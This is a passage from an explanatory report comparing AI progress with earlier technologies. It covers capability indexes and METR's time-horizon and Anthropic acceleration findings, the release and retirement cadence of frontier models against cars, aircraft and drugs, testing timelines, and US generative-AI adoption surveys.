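probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. If one model took only easy tests and another only hard ones, the method can still compare them as long as other models took both.

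Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126, with an interval from 115 to 133, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Time horizons also grew about 40 percent faster from October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests this more carefully. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others included a line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential, and a pair of separate lines for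 reasoning models and other models. (Reasoning models, which work at length before answering, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.) Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, progress clearly accelerated compared with a straight line from 2023. For time horizons, a straight line on the logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so acceleration means that the doubling time got shorter. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish how large it was.

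WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Still, the exception fits Epoch AI's observation that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Automatic checking lets developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer, and they have put much of their effort into this kind of training. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

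### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies train and use models that they have not released, so public results can lag behind what the most advanced developers have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

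METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

This result is more striking because the baseline begins in March 2024, just before the ECI's rate of increase nearly doubled, so METR compared the past year with a period that was already fast. If both estimates hold, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled on top of an industry-wide near-doubling, although the two indexes use different tests.

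When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration easier to see, and it raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

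METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* examines an earlier jump in ability. Anthropic credited that jump to human research and said the AI models available then had not helped significantly, so if METR is right, AI's contribution is recent.

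The contribution would also have to be large. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how large in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra assumes that half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report. Both numbers are uncertain, because the first depends on a very simple model of research and the second on staff judging how much a tool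 speeds them up, which people often do poorly.

Outsiders cannot check the central judgement, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. The public evidence makes a speed-up at Anthropic likely on tasks with clear answers, but readers have to trust METR on the claim that AI caused most of it.

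### The missing unit

None of these figures is directly comparable with the speed of aircraft or the price of memory. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour is twice as fast as one flying at 400, whoever measures them, but a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one with 130, because Epoch AI chose both numbers to set the scale. The scale resembles Celsius, where 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

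The numbers Epoch AI chose as anchors don't affect comparisons between rates of change. If the best score rises by 8 points one year and 16 the next, the pace has doubled. But calling this a doubling assumes that a point means the same at 150 as at 130. Stretching the top of the scale would make the same models show more acceleration, and squeezing it enough would make the acceleration disappear. The index spaces its points so that each one changes the log-odds of solving a given question by the same amount. This rule is consistent, but equal changes in log-odds aren't necessarily equal changes in practical usefulness.

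Time horizons are measured in real units of time, but equal proportional gains are not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

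On the newer task set, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 5.3 hours. The horizon grew more than tenfold in the first nine months and about fivefold in the next nine. Despite this apparent slowdown, the second gain may well have been the larger improvement, because much of the first fell in the range where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI.

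Benchmark designers also choose tasks to suit the models available at the time. A test that every model passes or every model fails cannot show which models are better, so designers add harder tasks as models improve. Each change can alter the measured trend, as Time Horizon 1.1 did. Aircraft speed, by contrast, can be measured in the same units however fast aircraft become.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including uncertainty from failed attempts and tasks that no person finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in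 every version of the analysis. An error that changes all horizons by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data.

A steady trend on benchmark tasks is weak evidence of how well AI does other work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

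Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons others had inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. Part of the gap reflects the kind of task, since Naam compares inferred values with messy work inside companies. The comparison is still strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

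These measures therefore support comparisons between AI now and AI a few years ago on well-specified tasks. The price of a fixed level of performance is a safer guide for comparing AI with older technologies, because at least the price is in dollars for both.

### One trend or two technologies

Even the comparison with AI's own past depends on which curve is fitted to the data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's original data and found that growth passed its steepest point on June 6, 2025. Their fuller model treats AI ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning that developers later added, each with its own S-curve. In this account, base models passed their steepest point in November 2024, but overall ability kept rising because reasoning was starting to improve quickly. Reasoning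 would reach its steepest point in June 2026, and without another breakthrough, growth would then level off.

The simple S-curve fitted METR's horizons far better than an exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate the score. METR instead fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the same percentage error equal weight at any length. Ge and colleagues also tested the curves on the data used to fit them. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

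METR's later results count against the simple S-curve. The original estimates gave OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5, released that August, 138 minutes. If growth was steepest in June, halfway to the ceiling, the ceiling would be around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was close to five hours on the same tasks that November, though with a wide uncertainty interval, and by the following May METR needed its warning about values above 16 hours. METR had argued against fitting S-curves while growth shows no sign of slowing, because small changes in the early data then produce very different ceilings.

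The model with two technologies is harder to dismiss. Both it and Epoch AI's best-performing fit have a new phase beginning with reasoning models, but they differ on whether that phase continues in a straight line or bends. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up through October 2026 supports the straight line or something steeper. But Ge and colleagues expect growth to continue whenever a new technology arrives in time, and AI that helps with its own development could be the next one. Their model can therefore fit almost any outcome after the fact, and it is of little use for forecasting unless someone can predict breakthroughs.

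### Forecasts and revenue as checks

Whether AI has moved faster than informed people expected depends on what they were forecasting. Some close observers underestimated progress on benchmarks. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, well below METR's estimate of 1.9-fold for Anthropic.

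By contrast, the original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very fast progress, overestimated AI's ability on work inside companies. It implied task lengths more than 110 times those Naam reports from OpenAI and Google, again at an 80 percent success rate.

Revenue does not depend on any benchmark and is harder to game than a test score, but it also reflects prices and the number of customers. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. If two companies start with revenues of 100 and 10 and grow at constant rates of 3.5-fold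 and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

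## How often AI models are replaced, compared with cars, aircraft and drugs

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically released a new top model about two and a half months after their previous one, down from nearly six months in 2023. Carmakers usually keep a design for around five years, and a drug's active molecule never changes after approval. But AI companies sometimes rename a model after a small change or keep the old name after a large one, so how much faster AI models are replaced depends on what counts as a new model.

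### The interval between top models

The table below lists the models that each company released as the top of its general-purpose range. A model first released as a preview is counted once, from the preview date. The table excludes smaller and cheaper versions, models specialised in fields such as programming or biology, and models open only to approved customers. Most of the recent dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's record of changes to its Gemini API, which lets outside programs use its models. The date for GPT-6.2 comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Older dates come from Epoch AI's list of model scores and from launch announcements.

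| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude (Mar 14), Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | PaLM 2 (May 10), Gemini Pro (Dec 13) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 23), Gemini 2.0 (Dec 11) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
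| 2026, to Dec 5 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 24), GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19), Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13) |

Some entries are judgement calls. Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper Flash line, but Google presented it as its most intelligent model for programming and agent work. Gemini 1.5 Pro is dated from its general release, although some developers had access earlier.

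The next table gives the median number of days between a company's successive top models. Each interval is counted in the year the newer model came out, and the number of intervals is in brackets.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 (1) | 126 (2) | 217 (1) | 175 (4) |
| 2024 | 156 (2) | 106 (2) | 182 (2) | 142 (6) |
| 2025 | 98 (5) | 75 (5) | 171 (2) | 93 (12) |
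| 2026 | 75 (5) | 70 (6) | 93 (3) | 74 (14) |

The early medians are based on very few intervals, but all three companies sped up. In 2026, a customer willing to switch between them had a new top model to consider every 24 days on average.

A looser rule for which models count gives shorter intervals. Anthropic also released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in 2026, both large models that it placed close to its Fable models at a lower price. Counting them cuts Anthropic's median interval from 70 days to 44. Google released three more Flash models between July and September, and counting those cuts its median from 93 days to 52.

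The gaps are much longer if only whole-number versions count. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. Claude 5 came nearly 13 months after Claude 4, and Gemini 4 came 11 months after Gemini 3. So an AI generation in 2026 lasts somewhere between six weeks and a year, depending on how different a model has to be to count as a new generation.

### Changes that the name hides

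Version names are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the later one scores 4 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude Opus 4.1 scores less than 1 point above Opus 4. The finished version of OpenAI's o1 scores 7 points above o1-preview, a bigger gain than from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. These comparisons are rough because each score is uncertain by several points.

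One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI offers developers a model called "chat-latest", which matches the model ChatGPT currently runs for certain subscribers. OpenAI introduced the name on May 5, 2026, and had put a new version behind it four times by October 7. In May 2025, Google began sending requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version, even though the name developers typed still contained the March date.

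A repair can change how a model behaves even if its version stays the same. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault that had weakened the models' understanding of images, and advised customers who used images to rerun their tests.

### How long a model stays available

Developers can usually use a model for a year or more, even after a better one is released, so several generations are in use at once. The lifetimes of Claude models have shortened, based on their release dates and the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Claude 2 lasted 24 months and Claude 3 Opus 22 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 each lasted 12 or 13 months.

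OpenAI keeps its models somewhat longer. It plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after GPT-5's release and almost 20 months after o3's. Google retired both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, each exactly a year after its release, according to Google Cloud.

These dates apply to developers, and users of the companies' own apps can lose access to a model sooner. Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from the Claude app's menu in January 2026, five months after launch, while developers could use it until August.

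OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its generally available models and Anthropic promises at least 60 days, but companies can withdraw previews much faster. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, less than four months after launching it. It gave 11 days' notice, and a developer in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* pointed out that Google had promised two weeks in its rules. Another developer complained that the replacement was worse at writing, especially humour.

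Models in general release can also be replaced quickly. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, with an introductory price set to last until the end of December. On October 8, 56 days after the launch, it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Retiring an AI model also takes it out of use more completely than retiring a product does in most industries. When a carmaker stops selling a model, the cars already sold stay on the road, and the average car in the United States is more than 12 years old. When Anthropic retires a model, every customer of its own service loses it on the same day. Open-weight models are an exception, because people who have downloaded them can keep using them. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they are still studying. It has committed to preserving its models and hopes to make old ones available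 again.

### Product generations in older industries

Volkswagen introduced eight generations of the Golf between 1974 and 2019, with a median of six years between them. Toyota introduced twelve generations of the Corolla between 1966 and 2018, or one every 4.7 years on average. Both companies also made smaller changes within each generation, much as AI companies do between whole-number versions.

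Airliners change even more slowly. The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, and its three later generations followed at intervals of roughly 13 to 19 years. Boeing delivered its last 747 in 2023, more than half a century after the first. A single airliner often flies for about 25 years.

Of these products, drugs change the least. A manufacturer can change a medicine's dose, coating or label, but a different active molecule is a different drug and needs its own trials. The cholesterol drug atorvastatin, approved in the United States in 1996, is the same molecule today. Developing a new drug commonly takes ten years or more, so its design is already years old when it goes on sale.

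| Product | Typical time between generations |
|---|---|
| Top AI model, any new version (2026) | 74 days |
| Top AI model, new whole number (most recent) | 11 to 13 months |
| iPhone | about 1 year |
| Toyota Corolla | 4.7 years |
| Volkswagen Golf | 6 years |
| Boeing 737 | 13 to 19 years |
| Drug molecule | no change after approval |

A new Golf is probably best compared with a new whole-number version of an AI model, since both usually bring a substantial redesign. On that basis, AI companies replace their models about as often as Apple replaces the iPhone, and roughly five times as often as carmakers replace a car. The roughly thirtyfold difference between AI and the Golf implied by the 74-day figure is based on comparing minor AI versions with major car redesigns.

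### How much time testers have

Minor versions still matter for testing because evaluators can't know in advance that a change is minor. METR needs at least a week or two to estimate a model's time horizon, and spends part of that time learning how the model behaves on a small set of practice tasks. The roughly 1,000 test runs that follow should take a day, but the software often fails partway and some tasks need repair.

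METR's procedure takes one to two weeks, which fits easily into a 74-day interval if testing starts early enough. METR published its estimates for o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 within a day of each release, so it must have had access beforehand. Outside testers don't always get one to two weeks. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of o3 less than a week for safety checks, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months.

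When testing finishes after a model's release, much of its time as the company's top model has already passed. METR measured six of the top models released between November 2025 and March 2026, and its results came 15 to 77 days after release, with a median of about 45. By then, typically more than 60 percent of the time until the company's next top model had passed. The longest delay was for Gemini 3 Pro. METR added its estimate for the model on February 3, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, and the older model was no longer available by March 9. These delays overstate how long testing takes, because they partly reflect METR's limited staff and its choice of which models to test first.

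Testers may also examine a different model from the one that goes on sale. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers criticised GPT-6.2 for getting stuck in loops and stopping before finishing a task, and that OpenAI then suggested some of them had missed last-minute improvements. The improvements may well have been real, so the earlier results may not fully apply to the released model.

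Drugs and aircraft go through far longer tests than AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration describes three phases of clinical trials before approval, which take several months, up to two years, and one to four years. Boeing flew the 787 for about 20 months before regulators certified it in 2011, and Airbus flew the A350 for about 15 months before its certification. At the 2026 pace, an AI company would release five to twenty top models during a final-phase drug trial. A year-long study of a chatbot's users would probably finish around the time the company retired the model.

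Some of this difference is harmless. Drug trials take years partly because diseases develop slowly, while a computer can run a thousand software tasks in a day. More staff and earlier access could make AI testing much faster, but a study of how months of chatbot use affect people would still take months.

Evaluators can also study a company continuously instead of one model at a time. During the eleven weeks METR's staff spent at Anthropic in 2026, the company launched Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. METR's assessment covered the company's overall rate of progress, so it did not become obsolete with each launch.

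### Small steps and shared parts

Old test results can still be useful when a new model comes out, because successive models have a lot in common. All the main companies build on the transformer, train on overlapping collections of text, and reuse methods that worked last time. Anthropic called Opus 4.1 an incremental update. The image fault in GPT-6 Sol also affected GPT-6 Luna, so a tester who found it in one would have had good reason to look for it in the other. Outsiders can't easily judge how far results carry over, though, because the companies publish little about what they changed.

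Most of the gain in ability also comes from a few releases. OpenAI's top models gained 26 points on the ECI over eight releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The o1-preview and o3 releases account for 63 percent of that gain, though the finished version of o1 had already made part of o3's improvement. GPT-5.1 scored only a quarter of a point higher than GPT-5. Later releases may follow the same pattern. Rojas reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The lower cost may have mattered more to many customers than the higher score.

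Companies can release new models often without any of them overtaking the leader. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year after March 2023. In that time Anthropic released Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 and Google released Gemini Pro, but all three scored well below GPT-4. As of mid-2026, the longest lead since then was o1's, which lasted a little over three months. Leads have shortened partly because progress is faster, but they would also have shortened if each company had kept improving at its old rate while more rivals caught up, because closely matched companies overtake one another more often.

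## How many people use AI, and how soon, compared with earlier technologies

In the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, about 62 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. By this measure, AI has spread faster than the internet, which took about seven years from its opening to commercial traffic to reach 60 percent, and the personal computer, which took 22 years to reach 70 percent. But by another count, AI use in the United States is only 31 percent. And once a third or more of Americans had televisions or smartphones, those technologies spread about as fast as AI is spreading now.

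### How the main US survey works

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, measured AI use in nearly the same way as the US government had measured computer use forty years earlier. In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, began to include questions on whether people used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. The three economists asked matching questions about generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that copies the government survey's structure. They first gave a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and they replaced "at home" with "outside your job" because people also use AI on their phones away from home.

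More than 10,000 people answered the survey in August and November 2024. They belonged to a commercial panel of about 15 million members, which is not a random sample of Americans. Bick and colleagues therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, income and education, and weighted the answers to match the government survey on employment and occupation as well. People who join online panels may well be keener on technology than others of the same age and job, and weighting can't correct for that.

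Two checks suggest that this problem is small. A second online panel gave 40.7 percent in December 2024, compared with 39.6 percent in the main survey, though it could share the same bias. A Pew Research Center survey is a better check because it recruited people by postal address and included those without internet access. In February 2024, 27 percent of its respondents under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. The figure in the main survey six to nine months later was 29 percent, so a large overcount is unlikely.

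The original 39.6 percent was too low. The survey had first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest of the questions. In August 2025 Bick and colleagues randomly assigned respondents either to this order or to one that asked about use first. In the first group 79.6 percent said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4 percent in the second, perhaps because some people guessed that a "no" would shorten the survey. Correcting for this raised the 2024 estimates by 5 to 6 points, to about 45 percent.

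The correction also changed a main result. The draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reported that AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer, but the version published in 2026 reports that AI spread faster.

The quarterly figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*:

| Quarter | Share of US adults aged 18–64 using generative AI |
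|---|---|
| 2024, third | 44.6% |
| 2024, fourth | 46.3% |
| 2025, first | 48.0% |
| 2025, second | 51.9% |
| 2025, third | 54.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 55.9% |
| 2026, first | 57.9% |
| 2026, second | 61.8% |

The rise is steady over the whole period, but changes from one quarter to the next mean little. In FRED's companion series for work, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), the share of workers using AI on the job fell from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0 percent in the fourth, probably mostly because of sampling noise.

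### AI, the internet and the PC at the same age

Bick and colleagues compared the adoption of personal computers (PCs), the internet and generative AI by measuring from each technology's first mass-market product. They chose August 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its model; April 1995 for the internet, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and commercial traffic took over; and November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT launched. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the year of each technology's first mass-market product.

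Two years after its launch, generative AI had reached 39.6 percent of working-age adults, or 45 percent after the correction. The internet was at 20 percent after two years, 60 percent after seven, and about 90 percent two decades later. The PC was at 20 percent after three years, the earliest point with data. AI's lead over the PC would be wider if the count started in 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale, because the PC would then have taken seven years to reach 20 percent.

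The comparison with the internet is weaker than the one with the PC because the government survey asked about internet use only from 2001. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that reusing the government's questions had let the team compare the technologies directly, but the figures for the internet's first six years come from the International Telecommunication Union, which uses subscriber records to estimate use among people of all ages. Children and pensioners lower that average, and the AI survey leaves out both groups. The two internet series agree closely in the years when they overlap, so this bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 45 percent and 20 percent.

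Most of AI's lead over the PC comes from use outside work. According to the draft, 27 percent of workers used AI on the job after two years, and 25 percent used a computer on the job after three. Outside work, the shares were 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for the PC. Employers usually bought the computers used at work, but people had to buy their own for home. The IBM PC started at $1,565, while ChatGPT had a free version from launch.

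The early users of AI and computers were also similar. Workers with a degree were about twice as likely as others to use AI in 2024, much as they had been with computers in 1984. But men used AI at work more than women did, by 7.5 percentage points, whereas women had used computers more than men, by 6 points, because so many secretaries had them.

*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) criticises comparisons like these, which match technologies by time since launch, because they mix how fast a technology spread with how unequally it spread. The gap between groups tends to change as a technology becomes common, so the paper recommends comparing gaps at the same level of use. This objection matters little for AI and the PC at work, which were at nearly the same level, 27 and 25 percent. It matters more for AI and the internet, which were at very different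 levels after the same number of years.

### Electricity, telephones, television, smartphones and a drug class

Figures for older technologies count households rather than people, because a household usually shared one connection or set. According to the US Census Bureau's historical statistics, 8 percent of homes had electricity in 1907, 35 percent in 1920 and 68 percent in 1930. About 41 percent had a telephone in 1930, but only 31 percent in 1933, because many families gave theirs up during the Depression. The share with a telephone passed half in 1946. Television went from 9 percent of homes in 1950 to 65 percent in 1955 and 87 percent in 1960. Smartphones are personal, so surveys count individual owners. Pew found that 35 percent of US adults had one in 2011 and 56 percent in 2013.

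| Technology | Clock starts | Half reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (homes) | 1877, first commercial service | 1946 | about 70 |
| Electricity (homes) | 1882, first central power station in New York | about 1925 | about 43 |
| PC (homes) | 1981, IBM PC | about 2000 | about 19 |
| Television (homes) | 1946, sets return to shops after the war | 1954 | about 8 |
| Internet (people) | 1995, commercial traffic | 2001 or 2002 | 6 to 7 |
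| Smartphone (adults) | 2007, iPhone | about 2013 | about 6 |
| Generative AI (adults 18–64) | 2022, ChatGPT | spring 2025 | about 2.5 |

AI reached half the population sooner than earlier technologies did, but its recent growth has been similar to theirs. The share of people using AI rose 17 percentage points between August 2024 and May 2026, or about 10 points a year. Television also grew by about 10 points a year, from 45 percent of homes in 1953 to 65 percent in 1955, as did smartphones from 2011 to 2013. Internet use grew by an average of 8 points a year as it rose from 20 to 60 percent.

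AI's lead therefore comes mostly from its fast early adoption. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 18 percent of US adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, eight months after launch. Television took roughly five years from 1946 to reach that share of homes. People could try ChatGPT in a minute on a device they already owned, whereas to watch television at home they had to buy a set, have it delivered, and live near a station.

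GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, show how much slower adoption can be when people need permission and money. These drugs lower blood sugar and reduce appetite. US regulators approved the first one in 2005, Ozempic for diabetes in 2017 and Wegovy for weight loss in 2021. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, 12 percent of US adults had ever taken one by May 2024, and 18 percent by November 2025. The share currently taking one rose from 6 to 12 percent over the same period.

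That is very fast for a prescription drug that most users have to inject, but it is far below AI's share, whether we count from 2005, 2017 or 2021. Patients need a prescription, list prices have been around $1,000 a month, and about half of those who had taken the drugs told KFF they were hard to afford. Many adults also have no medical reason to take one, so the potential share of users is smaller than for a chatbot.

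### Why counts of American users disagree

Three organisations measured AI use in the United States in the first half of 2026 and got roughly 62, 50 and 31 percent. The 50 percent figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, and the 31 percent figure comes from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

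| Source | Date | People covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | April to June 2026 | adults aged 18–64 | answering yes to using generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 61.8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | all adults | saying they use AI chatbots | about half |
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | ages 15–64 | using a generative AI product, estimated from device data | 31.3% |

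Differences in age range and date account for nearly all of the gap between the two surveys. Pew includes people aged 65 and over, who make up nearly a quarter of US adults, and roughly three quarters of them never use a chatbot. If half of all adults use one, the share among those under 65 must be about 57 percent. Bick and colleagues found 57.9 percent in the same calendar quarter. The match is partly luck, since Pew's figures are rounded and "chatbot" is narrower than "generative AI".

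The wording matters more in surveys about work. In February 2026, Gallup asked employees about "AI", and half said they used it in their jobs, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In Pew's survey that month, 38 percent of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work. Someone who uses AI only through scheduling software might answer yes to Gallup and no to Pew.

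Microsoft's figure is an estimate based on device activity, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. Microsoft can see visits to 19 AI tools, mainly on Windows desktops and tablets. It then scales the numbers up to account for how many people in each country own such devices, how much of the country's internet use happens on phones, and how many users share data with Microsoft. Anyone who visits one of the tools at least once in the period counts as a user.

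Microsoft's definition of use is generous but its result is low, which suggests that its method misses many people. The most likely gap is phone use, which Microsoft mostly has to infer from computer use. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* uses browsing records from home computers and warns that they probably understate AI use for a similar reason. Occasional use doesn't explain the difference, because nearly 90 percent of the people who said they used generative AI in May 2026 used it every week, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). Those weekly users were more than half of all working-age adults.

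The surveys are more credible for the United States, since two of them agree despite recruiting people in different ways. Respondents can exaggerate, but the surveys' figures would have to be nearly twice the true rate for Microsoft's figure to be right. Microsoft's data are more useful for comparing countries, because the company applies one method everywhere. The comparison is still rough where people mostly go online by phone, or where Microsoft has little data, as in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

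### The world share and the figure of 53 percent

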